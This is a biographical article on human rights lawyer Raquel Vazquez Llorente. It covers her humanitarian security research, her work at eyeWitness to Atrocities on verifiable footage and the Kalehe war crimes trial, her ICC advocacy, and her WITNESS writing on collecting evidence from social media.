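# Raquel Vazquez Llorente: a professional biography, from eyeWitness to Atrocities to WITNESS and Google

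## Legal training and humanitarian security work, to 2015

Raquel Vazquez Llorente is a lawyer, trained in Spain, who works on whether people can trust photos and videos of atrocities, first as evidence in court and later in public debate about AI-made media. She was a researcher at the European Interagency Security Forum by August 2014 and was still there a year later. She then worked as a legal adviser at eyeWitness to Atrocities, which makes an app for recording verifiable footage, and was Senior Legal Advisor there in 2019–20. From about 2020 she represented the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) at the International Criminal Court. By April 2023 she was at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video, and she now works on AI policy at Google. *Speaker details*, the International Bar Association's notes for an event in April 2023, gives the order of the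 middle posts, and *Raquel Vázquez*, an undated page from the speakers' bureau Grupo BCC, lists the Google post. Much of the public record of her career consists of such notes, which speakers usually supply themselves.

### Training and first posts

She took a joint degree in law and business administration at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, a course of at least six years. In an August 2015 email interview, Women in Foreign Policy's *Raquel Vazquez Llorente*, she said that law had taught her to be thorough and to structure her reasoning. Through the business half of the degree, she won scholarships to the Sorbonne in Paris and to Singapore Management University. She also has an MSc in International Strategy and Diplomacy from the London School of Economics. The CV printed with the 2015 interview omits the MSc, but Oxford Faculty of Law's *Raquel Vázquez Llorente*, a profile from her time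 there as a research visitor in 2019–20, includes it, so she probably took it between the interview and the profile. The International Bar Association notes list her admission to the Madrid Bar but don't give the year.

Her early jobs were short, and few have firm dates. Before finishing her degree, she went to Israel for a three-month internship and stayed nine months. At the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, she worked with lawyers on the removal of stateless people and on abuses against minors by state forces. She then helped two professors at Tel Aviv University research identity in North Africa and Kurdistan. The Arab Spring was beginning, which dates this work to around the turn of 2011. Her CV also lists a research fellowship at Grameen Bank, the microcredit lender in Bangladesh, and a job as community liaison manager for the Mines Advisory Group, a charity that clears landmines.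 The Mines Advisory Group job is probably the "deployment on weapons control in Libya" that she mentioned to Women in Foreign Policy. Straight after Libya, she helped write a handbook on the rights of victims of armed violence for the charity Action on Armed Violence.

Other posts were closer to her later work. On a fellowship in Cambodia, she assisted the prosecution at the UN-backed Khmer Rouge tribunal. There she also got the idea for a National Geographic project on religious persecution under Pol Pot, which she staffed with Cambodians under 25 and a group of friends. She spent six months as an intern in the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, known as core international crimes. The ICC may take a case only where national courts are unwilling or unable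 to deal with it genuinely, a rule called complementarity. Her section advised the prosecutor on whether there was enough to open an investigation, and part of her job was to assess what national courts were already doing. At the British legal charity Reprieve, she worked for Crofton Black, an investigator of the CIA's secret detention programme. According to GISF's *The CommsTech Team*, the investigations she assisted there supported the defence of Guantánamo detainees and of drone-strike victims in Pakistan and Yemen.

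### The European Interagency Security Forum

The European Interagency Security Forum (EISF), since renamed the Global Interagency Security Forum (GISF), is a network of people who handle security at humanitarian agencies. It represented 66 Europe-based agencies in 2014 and 75 in 2015, and was funded by their contributions and by grants from the American, Swiss and British governments. Vazquez Llorente's title was Researcher in EISF publications from 2014 and 2015, and Research Advisor by August 2015. She ran projects from concept note to publicity, did field research and looked after the library.

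Aid agencies have traditionally had three ways to stay safe. They can put up walls and hire guards, deter attackers by threatening consequences, or rely on acceptance, which means that local people and armed groups tolerate an agency because they know it and understand its purpose. Acceptance depends on talking to people, and by 2014 much of that talking had moved to phones. This shift is the background to *Communications Technology and Humanitarian Delivery* (Vazquez Llorente and Wall, 2014), a volume of eleven articles from a project Vazquez Llorente coordinated. Her co-editor, Imogen Wall, is a former BBC journalist who advises on communication in disasters.

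Their introduction begins with an attack in Mogadishu in June 2013. Seven militants from the Somali group Al Shabaab attacked the UN Development Programme's compound with a truck bomb and forced their way in. Twelve people died, in addition to the attackers. The group tweeted throughout, and its tweets became the first source of news about the attack. It falsely claimed to control the whole compound, and ended with a picture of the bombed office and a taunt addressed to the UN's representative by name. After an earlier incident, in which a disgruntled former employee was responsible for the deaths of two aid workers, the group had falsely claimed responsibility and published personal details of the victims, which it had obtained by unknown means.

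Vazquez Llorente and Wall argue from such cases that agencies had adopted digital tools faster than they had considered what the tools expose. An agency that pays people by phone holds their financial data, and one that registers displaced families holds their contact details, either of which a thief or a warring party may want. The editors add that agencies had invested in acceptance for a decade but forgotten to ask how staff safety changes when Skype calls replace "tea in the market". They partly blame how agencies are organised: security staff lacked technical skills, IT staff at headquarters lacked field experience, and most agencies treated the two subjects as unrelated. Security managers, they write, were "already behind the curve". The introduction mainly sets an agenda, giving no count of breaches or attacks and ending with a call for research.

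Some of the danger predated the technology. In his *Foreword* to the volume, Hugo Slim, an Oxford scholar of humanitarian ethics, remembers an office in northern Ethiopia in 1985 with a hand-cranked telephone. The local operator connected the calls, listened in and reported what was said to security officials.

### What the 2014 articles found

The articles also cover the benefits. Athalie Mayo, a UN security officer turned logistician, argues for using text messages alongside the handheld radios that agencies traditionally issued. A radio identifies its carrier as an employee of a foreign organisation, which could get a local staff member killed in Kandahar or attract robbers in Bangui. Most staff already carried a phone, and after earthquakes in Chile Mayo found that texts were more likely than calls to get through, though they sometimes arrived late. In a refugee camp in Rwanda, World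 Vision and its partners were sending about $140,000 a month by phone to 3,500 households, who no longer had to queue for rations. The most common complaint was that the network failed in the middle of a purchase.

Rory Byrne, who trains human rights workers in security, covers surveillance. A government that cannot read a message can still collect the data around it, such as the phone's location and the time of day, and so learn whom someone talks to and from where. Byrne also describes how Chinese intelligence operatives got into the networks of Tibetan organisations, in a case that became widely known in 2008. They sent emails that seemed to come from colleagues, and anyone who opened the attachment installed a program that recorded everything typed and sent it out. Encryption offers limited protection, because carrying it across some borders looks suspicious and people can be forced to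 give up their passwords. Daniel Gilman, of the UN's humanitarian office, cites reports from Syria that captors tortured people in touch with aid organisations for their Skype passwords, and that the accounts were then used to spread malicious software to aid workers.

Jesse Grayman and Bobby Anderson write about threats by text message in Aceh, the Indonesian province where a separatist war ended in 2005. In 2009 the former rebels' party stood for election for the first time, and people across the province received anonymous threats by text. One candidate received a warning that he would be shot if he went home. Five days before the vote, Grayman, an election observer, was in a restaurant when a text arrived saying that gunmen had killed a local party official. The report was true, and the murder was the sixth of its kind since February. Yet Anderson, who ran dozens of reintegration projects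 in Aceh, found that threats by text led to violence only three times in three and a half years. He and Grayman advise logging every message and number, and treating vague threats as a sign of the general mood. They advise responding to a threat if it contains a licence plate or a child's name, or arrives on a private number. They present this advice only as drawn from their own experience of one province after a peace deal.

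Anahi Ayala's article on the Central African Republic has the most bearing on Vazquez Llorente's later work. Ayala worked for Internews, an organisation that supports local media. Mobile networks covered 30% of the country and the internet 0.1%, but a fake BlackBerry with a camera and Bluetooth cost about $32. In 2014 young people were filming massacres on such phones and passing the clips to friends by Bluetooth or on memory cards, mostly within their own neighbourhood or ethnic group. Nobody outside these circles saw the films, so nobody could correct them. Someone could show an old video of a ruined village, say the destruction had happened the day before, and give viewers a reason to flee or look for weapons.

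Ayala could not say how much violence this caused, and the research she cites is mixed. One study of Iraq found fewer successful insurgent attacks where the phone network had expanded, and attributed this to surveillance and tip-offs. Another study found that phone coverage helped violent groups in Africa to organise. Ayala opposes blocking such channels, since people find others, and wants aid agencies to learn what circulates on them.

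Vazquez Llorente's other main publication with the European Interagency Security Forum (EISF) was more practical. She was project manager of *Security to go* (2015), a toolkit that James Davis of the church network ACT Alliance developed with EISF's coordinator, Lisa Reilly. It is for people with no security background who have to open an office in a hurry, and it fits on a memory stick. Its eleven modules, which include checklists, range from mapping who holds power locally to medical evacuation. It recommends marking every incident and near miss on a map with coloured pins, so that staff can see whether a place is getting worse. It also recommends keeping notes on local power-holders confidential, because an aid agency must not look as if it is gathering intelligence.

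### What a court needs to know about a video

Ayala's clips resemble the material that investigators of core international crimes often have to use. The ICC has no police force, and its investigators may reach a scene months or years after the killings, if the government lets them in. By then the bodies are gone and the survivors may be in another country. But the people who were present had phones, and their recordings are user-generated evidence. The term covers photos, video or other information that people make on their own devices and that may be used in legal proceedings.

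Before relying on such a video, judges need to know whether it bears on the charges (relevance) and whether it is what the person offering it says it is (authenticity). They will also ask for the chain of custody, the record of who held the video from when it was made until it was used in court. Rules differ between courts. ICC judges have wide discretion, and if they doubt a video's history, they may give it little weight instead of excluding it.

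Suppose prosecutors accuse a militia of burning a particular village in March and have a clip of a village on fire. Its relevance is easier to show than its authenticity, because the fire might be from last year or in another village. If the clip passed through a dozen phones by Bluetooth, investigators cannot establish a chain of custody, because nobody can name the person who filmed it and any of the phones' owners could have edited it. Investigators can compare the hills and rooftops with satellite images or look for a second video of the same fire, but this takes time and does not always settle whether the clip is authentic.

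Metadata, the data stored with a file about how, when and where someone made it, can shorten the work. It typically includes the time and the phone model, and the coordinates if the owner has left location services on. The same traces that Byrne warned aid workers about help investigators. But phone clocks can be wrong, free software can rewrite the fields, and many social media platforms strip metadata from uploaded pictures.

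A cryptographic hash can show whether a file has been altered. A program computes a short code, often 64 characters long, from the whole file. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single pixel produces a very different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct another file that matches. If someone records a video's hash on the day of an attack, and a court's expert computes the same hash three years later, the file has not changed in between. The hash is not evidence of what happened before someone computed it, so it can't show whether a scene was staged. It also matters who kept the record. If an investigator first computes the hash on receiving a video six months after the event, it can't show whether the file changed during those six months.

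## Legal adviser at eyeWitness to Atrocities

The International Bar Association (IBA), a worldwide body of lawyers and bar associations, began the project that became eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2011. People in conflict zones were risking their lives to film crimes on their phones, but the films had little effect in court because nobody could verify them. Four years of research followed. Wendy Betts, the project's director, explained in TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019) that her team consulted practising lawyers, looked at existing tools and read case law on what makes a recording admissible. The IBA launched the app for Android phones in June 2015. A non-profit organisation in London ran it, and the legal publisher LexisNexis hosted its server. By mid-2019 eyeWitness had four full-time staff, 40 volunteer lawyers and just over 7,000 recordings.

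Accounts of Vazquez Llorente's part in this differ. Oxford's Faculty of Law gives her title as Senior Legal Advisor and says she connected people documenting abuses with the investigators and prosecutors who might use their material. According to her speaker's note for a Trust & Safety Professional Association summit, she also led partnerships with technologists, litigation networks and activists. In *Deepfakes in the Dock*, an article for an American Bar Association magazine, Vazquez Llorente (2024) discloses that she was "involved in setting up the organization". The speakers' bureau Grupo BCC makes the strongest claim, that she "co-developed award-winning cryptographic software".

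She was still at the European Interagency Security Forum in August 2015, two months after the launch, so the first version of the app probably existed before she joined, though there was still an organisation to build around it. Her training is in law and business, so "co-developed" most likely means she helped decide what later versions had to do to satisfy a court.

### One photo, from the phone to the court

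A lawyer who finds a grave and wants a photo that will stand up at trial can take it with the eyeWitness app, which looks much like the phone's own camera. The app records the GPS coordinates, the date and time, the phone's movement, and nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, according to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*. The towers and networks can be used to check the coordinates, since a phone in one town should not detect towers in another.

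The app also computes a hash of the file at that moment. It encrypts the photo and metadata and stores them in a separate gallery, so a soldier who searches the phone won't see the picture among the owner's other photos. The owner can then send the file over the internet or hand it over on a memory card, according to UKAuthority's *Initiative by international lawyers' group makes atrocity videos admissable in court*. When the file reaches the server, eyeWitness computes the hash again and compares the two. One copy stays encrypted, lawyers work from another, and a log records who opened the file and when. The owner can share the photo elsewhere only after uploading it, which ensures that eyeWitness holds a master copy.

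Legal review comes next. Fifteen lawyers at one firm had worked on the project by September 2018, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018). They examined photos and videos, wrote background research and assembled dossiers that might go to a court, a war crimes unit or a UN inquiry. Betts says the people who took the footage control whether and how eyeWitness shares it.

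If the two hashes differ, the file changed somewhere between the phone and the server, but the mismatch doesn't show what changed. Painting out a body would cause a mismatch, but so would a bad connection that lost a few bytes. If a doctored version turns up online after the upload, eyeWitness can compare it with the master copy to see what was altered.

Vazquez Llorente calls this approach controlled capture, meaning that the software fixes the data at the moment of recording and maintains the chain of custody from then on. Many documentation apps do less. *Making Your Metadata Matter Part 2* (Betts and Vazquez Llorente, 2020), published on WITNESS's blog, warned about apps that compute a hash only later, for a photo already taken with the ordinary camera. It also warned that anyone who exports footage to a personal drive must then convince a court that nobody tampered with it there. Both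 points are correct, though they favour the product Betts and Vazquez Llorente worked on.

A defence lawyer could challenge a photo taken with the eyeWitness app. The photographer might have staged the scene or photographed a picture on a screen, and the hash would still match. A photo of a grave also can't show who dug it or what lay outside the frame. These limits make it hard to accept the claim in the International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness*, where IBA president Jaime Carey speaks of evidence that "cannot be altered or challenged".

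Metadata can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Making Your Metadata Matter*, Betts and Vazquez Llorente (2020) point out that phones commonly estimate altitude from air pressure and GPS, with errors that can reach tens of metres. An app that can't get a GPS reading may use the last location stored in the phone, which could be miles away. They suggest that anyone can test for this by taking a photo somewhere safe, switching off mobile data and Wi-Fi, and taking more photos some distance apart. If the coordinates don't change, the app is using the stored location. They also warn about apps that record the internet address from which a user uploads, because police can compel the service provider to say whose address it is and so find someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

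### The trial in Kalehe

The app was first used in a court case in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). In May 2012 fighters from the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR), a rebel group that Hutu refugees founded in eastern Congo after the 1994 genocide, attacked two villages in South Kivu. They accused the villagers of supporting a rival militia. In Lumenje they killed 14 people and burned houses and a primary school. Nine days later they killed about 30 people in Kamananga.

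In August 2018 a mobile military court sat in Kalehe, near the villages, to try two FDLR commanders, Gilbert Ndayambaje (known as Rafiki Castro) and Evariste Nizeimana (known as Kizito). The case became known as the *Affaire Castro et Kizito*. The commanders faced charges of murder and torture as crimes against humanity, and of looting and burning as war crimes. A hundred victims took part as civil parties, with their own lawyers and the right to claim compensation.

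Three organisations supported those lawyers. TRIAL International, a Geneva group that works on mass-crimes cases, helped them gather evidence and plan their legal strategy. WITNESS taught them how to film and preserve evidence. eyeWitness provided the app and secure storage, and Vazquez Llorente was one of the lawyers who worked on the case. In July 2017 one of the victims' lawyers went to the villages and filmed mass graves. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* recounts that the court later admitted the footage and watched an extract.

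Guy Mushiata, TRIAL International's human rights coordinator in the country, said the mood in the room "switched dramatically" when the footage came on. In SciDev.Net's *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes* (2019), his colleague Chiara Gabriele said the footage was used because it showed the size of the graves, which were too dangerous for the court to visit.

But the lawyer was filming five years after the killings. The app could support the claim that the lawyer was at that spot in July 2017 and that nobody had altered the video since. Other evidence had to identify the dead and connect them to the two men on trial, because the app could not. Betts has said that footage in general "cannot stand alone in a trial".

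On 21 September, in the provincial capital Bukavu, the court convicted both commanders and sentenced them to life in prison. It ordered them to pay $25,000 for each murder, $15,000 to each victim of torture, $10,000 for looting and $5,000 for burning. The victims had also asked the court to hold the Congolese state liable for failing to protect them, but the judges refused. This could leave victims without compensation, because convicts in such cases often can't pay.

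How much the footage contributed to the convictions is unclear. Debevoise & Plimpton, whose lawyers had volunteered for eyeWitness, called it "central to the convictions" four days after the verdict. JusticeInfo's *Mass atrocities?*, published some months later, pointed out that the full written judgment was still unavailable, so nobody could say how the judges had used the footage.

The participants have also described the "first" in different ways. The three organisations initially announced that video evidence was itself "an all-time first in DRC". Gabriele corrected this in 2019, saying that Congolese trials had used audio-visual evidence before and that the novelty was evidence from an app that supplied verification and a chain of custody. *The Role of Mobile Technology in Documenting International Crimes* (Gabriele, Matheson and Vazquez Llorente, 2021) makes the narrower claim that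 no court anywhere had previously admitted photographs taken with the eyeWitness app. Grupo BCC claims more broadly that Kalehe was the first case of any kind to use controlled capture for mass atrocities. This may well be true. Vazquez Llorente wrote in 2024 that eyeWitness was still the only ready-made tool of its type to have succeeded in court. But all these claims come from people who worked on the case or from organisations promoting them, so the 2021 wording is the safest.

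### Lessons and objections

Three former legal advisers on the case wrote the 2021 article, which appeared in a *Journal of International Criminal Justice* special issue on technology. That October, they described what they had learned in *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*, published by Just Security.

Their first lesson is to choose a tool suited to its purpose. Any party to a trial may ask how an app works, and if its makers can't produce the documents, the court may exclude the evidence. The app should run on phones that are easy to replace. Because these cases last for years, users also need to ask whether the organisation behind the app will still exist to support them.

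The second lesson is that training matters, because a good app doesn't make up for a poor investigation. To prove murder as a crime against humanity, prosecutors need to show a widespread or systematic attack on civilians as well as the killing itself. Careful photographs of one body don't document that attack. The authors think that local teams can learn to plan for this, but that the partnerships they need are expensive and rare.

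Gabriele and her co-authors also argue that funders should know exactly why existing apps are inadequate before financing a new one, and that money may be better spent on getting people to use a proven tool. More users would find more bugs, and an untested app could endanger people in a war zone. The argument is sensible, but following it would also direct money to established products such as eyeWitness.

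The most ambitious lesson is about local independence. International experts often "parachute" in with the legal and technical skills, leaving local groups to supply contacts and context. In the Kalehe case, advisers were based permanently in the DRC, and the team made the short video for the court with cheap, simple methods so that Congolese groups could use them again without the team's help.

Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor in Washington, and Adebayo Okeowo, a human rights lawyer at WITNESS, doubt in *Digital Evidence* (2025) that the field as a whole has moved in this direction. They argue that efforts to meet the standards of international courts moved expertise away from the communities that had started filming and towards institutions in the Global North. One of their examples is the shooting of protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos on 20 October 2020, which a witness known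 as DJ Switch streamed live. The Nigerian government denied the killings and accused her of spreading fake news. Four weeks later, CNN published an investigation that matched the protesters' videos, and many activists felt vindicated. Hamilton and Okeowo also saw a problem in this, because the protesters had needed an American broadcaster to make their own footage believable.

In their other example, local knowledge helped Rohingya archivists catalogue videos of atrocities in Myanmar. The archivists knew that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were separate places, where an outsider might have assumed a spelling mistake. The army had razed some villages so thoroughly that people had to go back in person and send the coordinates. Both examples come from work that WITNESS supported, and two cases are too few to establish a trend. Hamilton and Okeowo conclude that most communities need basic skills,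 such as searching for earlier copies of an image, more than advanced tools.

The Kalehe team's training and its low-cost video partly answer this criticism, but the app's design makes a full answer difficult. A court can trust the file because an organisation in London controls the storage and checks the hash, so the photographer never has a chance to change it. Congolese lawyers can learn to film, build a case and argue it without foreign help, but they can't take over the storage and checking without giving courts less reason to trust the file.

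The last lesson concerns equality of arms, the principle that neither side in a trial should be at a serious disadvantage in presenting its case. Gabriele and her co-authors accept that whoever understands the technology has an advantage. They want prosecutors and victims' lawyers to be able to explain their systems, and judges to know enough to question them.

This would be of limited help to a defendant, because an explanation from the other side can't replace an expert of their own. A defence expert could recompute a hash in seconds, but would also need to examine the app's code, the server's access log and the record of the original hash, all of which eyeWitness controls. The imbalance was greater in the Kalehe trial. SciDev.Net reports that TRIAL International and WITNESS, which were helping the victims' lawyers, had also trained judges and lawyers to recognise authentic digital images.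 The published accounts of the trial come almost entirely from the victims' side, and they don't mention a technical expert for the two commanders. The convictions may still be sound, but the trial is weak evidence that the app can withstand a well-equipped defence.

### eyeWitness in 2026

Use of the app has grown since the trial. The International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* reports more than 85,000 recordings by June 2025, over 900 training sessions and 104 dossiers sent to bodies including the UN and the ICC. The number of recordings had reached 100,000 by 30 October 2026, according to the association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*. More than half come from Ukraine, where people have used the app since 2017. Carrie Bowker has succeeded Betts as director.

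Results in court have been more modest. Four Ukrainian cases, all in Kharkiv, have relied on the footage. Three were compensation claims for damaged commercial property. In the fourth, a business challenged a tax decision because bombing had destroyed its office and financial records. None was a war crimes prosecution. The Kalehe judgment is the only conviction for atrocities in the IBA's tenth-anniversary list of achievements. Dossiers can take many years to lead to a trial, if they ever do, and investigators don't always disclose what they have used.

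### Oxford, Berkeley and the article with Lindsay Freeman

While still at eyeWitness, Vazquez Llorente was a research visitor at Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights for two terms, from autumn 2019 to early 2020. In the same period she was a visiting scholar at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley's law school. At Oxford she studied what happens to footage after someone has saved it. Activists and charities were building large digital archives that investigators might never see. The University of Oxford's notice for her talk there, *How is technology impacting international justice?*, raises the possibility that the UN's new investigative bodies for Syria, Islamic State and Myanmar could act as clearing houses for this material.

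Vazquez Llorente wrote an article about the ICC with Lindsay Freeman, who directed law and policy for the technology programme at Berkeley's Human Rights Center. It appeared in the same special issue as the Kalehe paper. States negotiated the court's rules in the 1990s, and home broadband and camera phones arrived between the signing of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998 and the treaty's entry into force in 2002. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Freeman and Vazquez Llorente (2021) ask whether those rules still work. Vazquez Llorente later summarised the difficulty as the volume, velocity and volatility of digital evidence: there is a lot of it, it arrives fast, and it can vanish or change before anyone saves it.

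Amending the treaty would be hard, so Freeman and Vazquez Llorente mostly propose new readings of the existing text. *How to Prepare the International Criminal Court for Our Digital Future* (2021) summarises the main ones. The prosecutor should be able to preserve data during a preliminary examination, before any formal investigation opens, for instance by having states ask phone and internet companies to keep user records for longer than usual. Article 56 of the Statute, which covers evidence that may be gone by the time of a trial, should be used for data about a country that investigators can't enter, since the data may be stored on a server elsewhere. Freeman and Vazquez Llorente concede that some ways of getting such data would be controversial.

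They also want the court to update its technical protocol for electronic evidence regularly and to pay for better systems, which defence lawyers and victims' representatives could use too. They recommend training for everyone from first responders to judges. These proposals would help create the equality of arms that was missing in Kalehe.

Another proposal could work against it. Article 54 obliges the prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. Investigators can't read millions of posts about a single incident, so the paper recommends that judges interpret this duty narrowly. Some limit is unavoidable, but the post that clears a defendant may be among those nobody opened, and the defence has far fewer people to look for it. The risk to the defendant would depend largely on who decides what is relevant and whether the defence can search the same collection.

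The ICC has since improved its ability to receive digital material. Quick argues in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (2026) that the court's methods for authenticating that material have not kept pace, and calls this one of the most consequential unresolved problems in international criminal procedure.

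## The International Criminal Court and the move to WITNESS

In about 2020 Vazquez Llorente left eyeWitness to become Permanent Representative to the ICC for FIDH, a Paris-based federation of national human rights organisations. She also headed its delegation in The Hague, according to *Raquel Vazquez Llorente*, a profile from an Obama Foundation leadership programme that selected her in 2020. She still held the post in October 2021, when the summary of Freeman and Vazquez Llorente's article on the court's rules appeared with her FIDH title.

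A representative of this kind has no formal role in the court's trials. The work is mostly meeting court officials, passing on what victims and member groups report, and lobbying the states that fund the court and elect its judges and prosecutor. In the winter of 2020–21, those states had to choose a prosecutor for a nine-year term and replace six judges, a third of the bench. Independent experts had also just given the court and its member states 384 recommendations for improvement. In a paper for the states' annual meeting, FIDH (2020) asked for a strategy to carry these out. When the states elected Karim Khan as prosecutor, FIDH's *With ICC at a crossroads, new prosecutor elected to lead Court's fight* called on him to help. Organisations usually issue such papers in their own name, so it is hard to tell how much of this was her work.

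She also sat on the ICC's Technology Advisory Board. The International Bar Association listed her as a member in April 2023, and a later Reuters Institute profile, *Raquel Vázquez Llorente*, lists her as a former member. Neither describes what she did there. Two other members, Jay Aronson and Enrique Piracés, mention the board in ICC Forum's *Cyber Evidence*, an online debate about open source evidence, meaning material anyone can find without special powers, such as public posts. According to one contribution to the debate, such evidence will be central to almost every ICC investigation of grave crimes, and the court will have to rethink parts of its bureaucracy and professional hierarchy to use it.

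### Evidence about Venezuela

Vazquez Llorente disclosed in her 2024 article that she was one of the lawyers who worked on a 2022 communication to the ICC about Venezuela. A communication is information about possible crimes that anyone may send to the prosecutor. The prosecutor doesn't have to act on it, and the sender doesn't become a party to any case. A referral from a member state has more legal effect, because it lets the prosecutor open an investigation without the judges' permission.

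According to the ICC, Argentina, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru referred Venezuela to the prosecutor in September 2018, requesting an investigation of alleged crimes against humanity there since February 2014. Khan opened a full investigation in November 2021, the court's first in Latin America.

The 2022 communication therefore added evidence to an open investigation. The Clooney Foundation for Justice submitted it with Foro Penal, a Venezuelan organisation that has represented victims of the government for over 15 years. According to the foundation's *CFJ and Foro Penal Submit Evidence of Crimes Against Humanity*, the two organisations named 11 officers of Venezuela's military counterintelligence directorate and set out their alleged roles in torture, arbitrary detention and sexual abuse. The victims were opposition members or people the government took for opponents. The evidence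 came from interviews with more than 50 people, including victims, relatives, journalists, and former prosecutors and judges.

The foundation's announcement doesn't mention Vazquez Llorente, but it credits Justice Rapid Response, which lends specialists to investigations, with technical help. She was on that organisation's roster by April 2023, which may be how she joined. The announcement doesn't mention photos or video, her usual speciality, so her main contribution may have been something else.

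The Venezuelan government had already tried to halt the investigation. In April 2022 it asked Khan to defer to its own investigators, citing the rule that the ICC acts only where national courts don't. Five days later Khan told the judges he would soon ask them to reject the request, according to Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela*. The investigation resumed in 2023. Khan then tried cooperating with the government, and during a visit in April 2024 the ICC (2024) announced an office in Caracas. The prosecution later closed it for lack of "real progress" with the government, according to *Venezuela accuses ICC of 'shirking' duties for closing Caracas office*.

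By July 2026 Nicolás Maduro was no longer president, but the new authorities were no friendlier to the court. AFP's *Venezuela to withdraw from International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that they had told the UN Venezuela would withdraw, and had accused the court of bias. The withdrawal doesn't end the investigation because, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect points out, the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while Venezuela was a member.

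On 2 December 2026 the acting prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, said the office was "very satisfied" with its progress and hoped to share more within weeks, according to La Verdad's *Fiscalía de la CPI "avanza" en caso de Venezuela* (2026). Niang's investigators can't enter Venezuela. They have relied on civil society groups and Venezuelans abroad, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Caso Venezuela* (2026). The 2022 communication is the kind of help Niang meant, but the prosecution hasn't said whether it used the material.

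### Head of law and policy at WITNESS

Vazquez Llorente moved to WITNESS sometime between October 2021 and February 2023. Two articles published that February on the international law blog Opinio Juris give her title as Head of Law and Policy, Technology Threats and Opportunities. Sam Gregory was the organisation's executive director. WITNESS, which the musician Peter Gabriel co-founded in 1992, teaches people to film abuses and use the footage to defend human rights. Before she joined, it had trained lawyers for the Kalehe case and published her advice on metadata on its blog.

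The technology programme tries to influence new tools while companies are still designing them. Before she arrived, for example, WITNESS had co-written the 2020 white paper of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led project on proving where media come from, according to WITNESS's *Archiving Human Rights*. She led a team, and in 2023 her work focused on AI and its effect on trust in footage, and on what her speaker's note for the Trust & Safety Professional Association called "accessing, collecting and archiving social media content" that might serve as evidence of core international crimes.

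### Evidence in private groups

Vazquez Llorente (2023) writes in *Internet Vigilantism or Justice for Mass Atrocities?* that social media platforms have become "unforeseen repositories of the worst moments of humanity". Investigators can use them to see what is happening in countries they can't enter. Much of the material is public, but her article is about posts in closed groups, which she thinks may increasingly contain evidence linking perpetrators to their crimes.

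Investigators generally join such groups under a false name. Some groups admit anyone who clicks a button, while others ask personal questions or require an existing member to vouch for the newcomer. Members' expectations of privacy vary just as widely. Private Telegram groups don't appear in searches, but people sometimes post links to them publicly. During the war in Ukraine, many private Facebook groups could grow as large as a small city.

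Vazquez Llorente compares joining a large online group to walking into a nightclub past a bouncer. She asks whether an investigator who gets in may watch and listen, whether they may stand close enough to record a conversation, and whether it matters if they came in disguise. Researchers in other fields disagree about the online equivalents. Some universities require only basic data protection, and others make researchers tell the group who they are and what they are collecting.

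Police do similar work, but in many countries the law regulates their undercover operations, and an oversight body can check whether an operation was legal, necessary and proportionate. A human rights organisation investigating on its own has no such body to consult. Vazquez Llorente warns that this encourages "online exceptionalism", in which people excuse a charity's methods because its cause is good, though they would condemn the same methods in anyone else.

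Deception can also ruin the evidence. Police may accept material from an investigator who used a false account only to observe a group with no strict entry process, provided that nobody paid for the information and the chain of custody is intact. If the investigator goes further, the material may be useful only as a lead.

She finds a partial model in Spain, where the *acusación popular* (popular accusation) lets any citizen or organisation bring certain crimes to trial without a prosecutor, even if the crime did not harm them. It played an important part in the arrest of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A group that uses it answers to a judge, supervision that most charities lack. But no other European country has an equivalent, and Vazquez Llorente acknowledges that it is controversial in Spain.

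Her own, more modest remedy includes ten questions for an organisation to answer before it joins a private group. The questions cover whether someone has already shared the link publicly, whether the information exists anywhere else, who is paying, whether the investigator will only observe, and how the organisation will use what it collects. An organisation could also set conditions in advance, such as joining private groups only for a court case and on a lawyer's instructions. She says funders should state what they won't pay for and could push for ethics panels, especially at organisations that rely on volunteers or have no in-house lawyers.

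The questions make a good checklist, but they don't settle hard cases. Suppose the only evidence of a massacre is in a group of 30 people who vet every newcomer. The importance of the evidence is a reason for joining the group, the members' privacy and the deception required are reasons against, and the list gives no way to weigh them. Vazquez Llorente says she didn't intend to be prescriptive. An ethics panel could at least make someone argue the other side, though an organisation that appoints its own panel can ignore it.

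### Saving posts before platforms remove them

Public posts are easier to reach but may not last, because platforms take down violent material under their own rules. The most violent posts can also be the best evidence. In August 2017, ICC judges issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. They relied mostly on social media material from his brigade's media centre, as Faucher recounts in *Social Media and Change in International Humanitarian Law Dynamics*. Gunmen killed Al-Werfalli in 2021, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

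Investigators are often much slower than that. Human Rights Watch points out that criminal investigations sometimes begin years after the crimes, when platforms have probably already removed the relevant posts. *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* (2024) reports that YouTube took down more than 15,000 videos early in the war in Ukraine. A company may keep a copy for a while after removing a post, but an investigator who never saw the post won't know to ask for it.

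The obvious safeguard against deletion is to copy everything early. Activists have built large archives this way, and a mass deletion of Syrian footage in 2017 showed why they were needed. In 2021, Freeman and Vazquez Llorente proposed early preservation for the ICC, which would have included bulk collection with automated tools. Human Rights Watch has called on platforms and others to develop a shared mechanism for preserving potential evidence and making it available.

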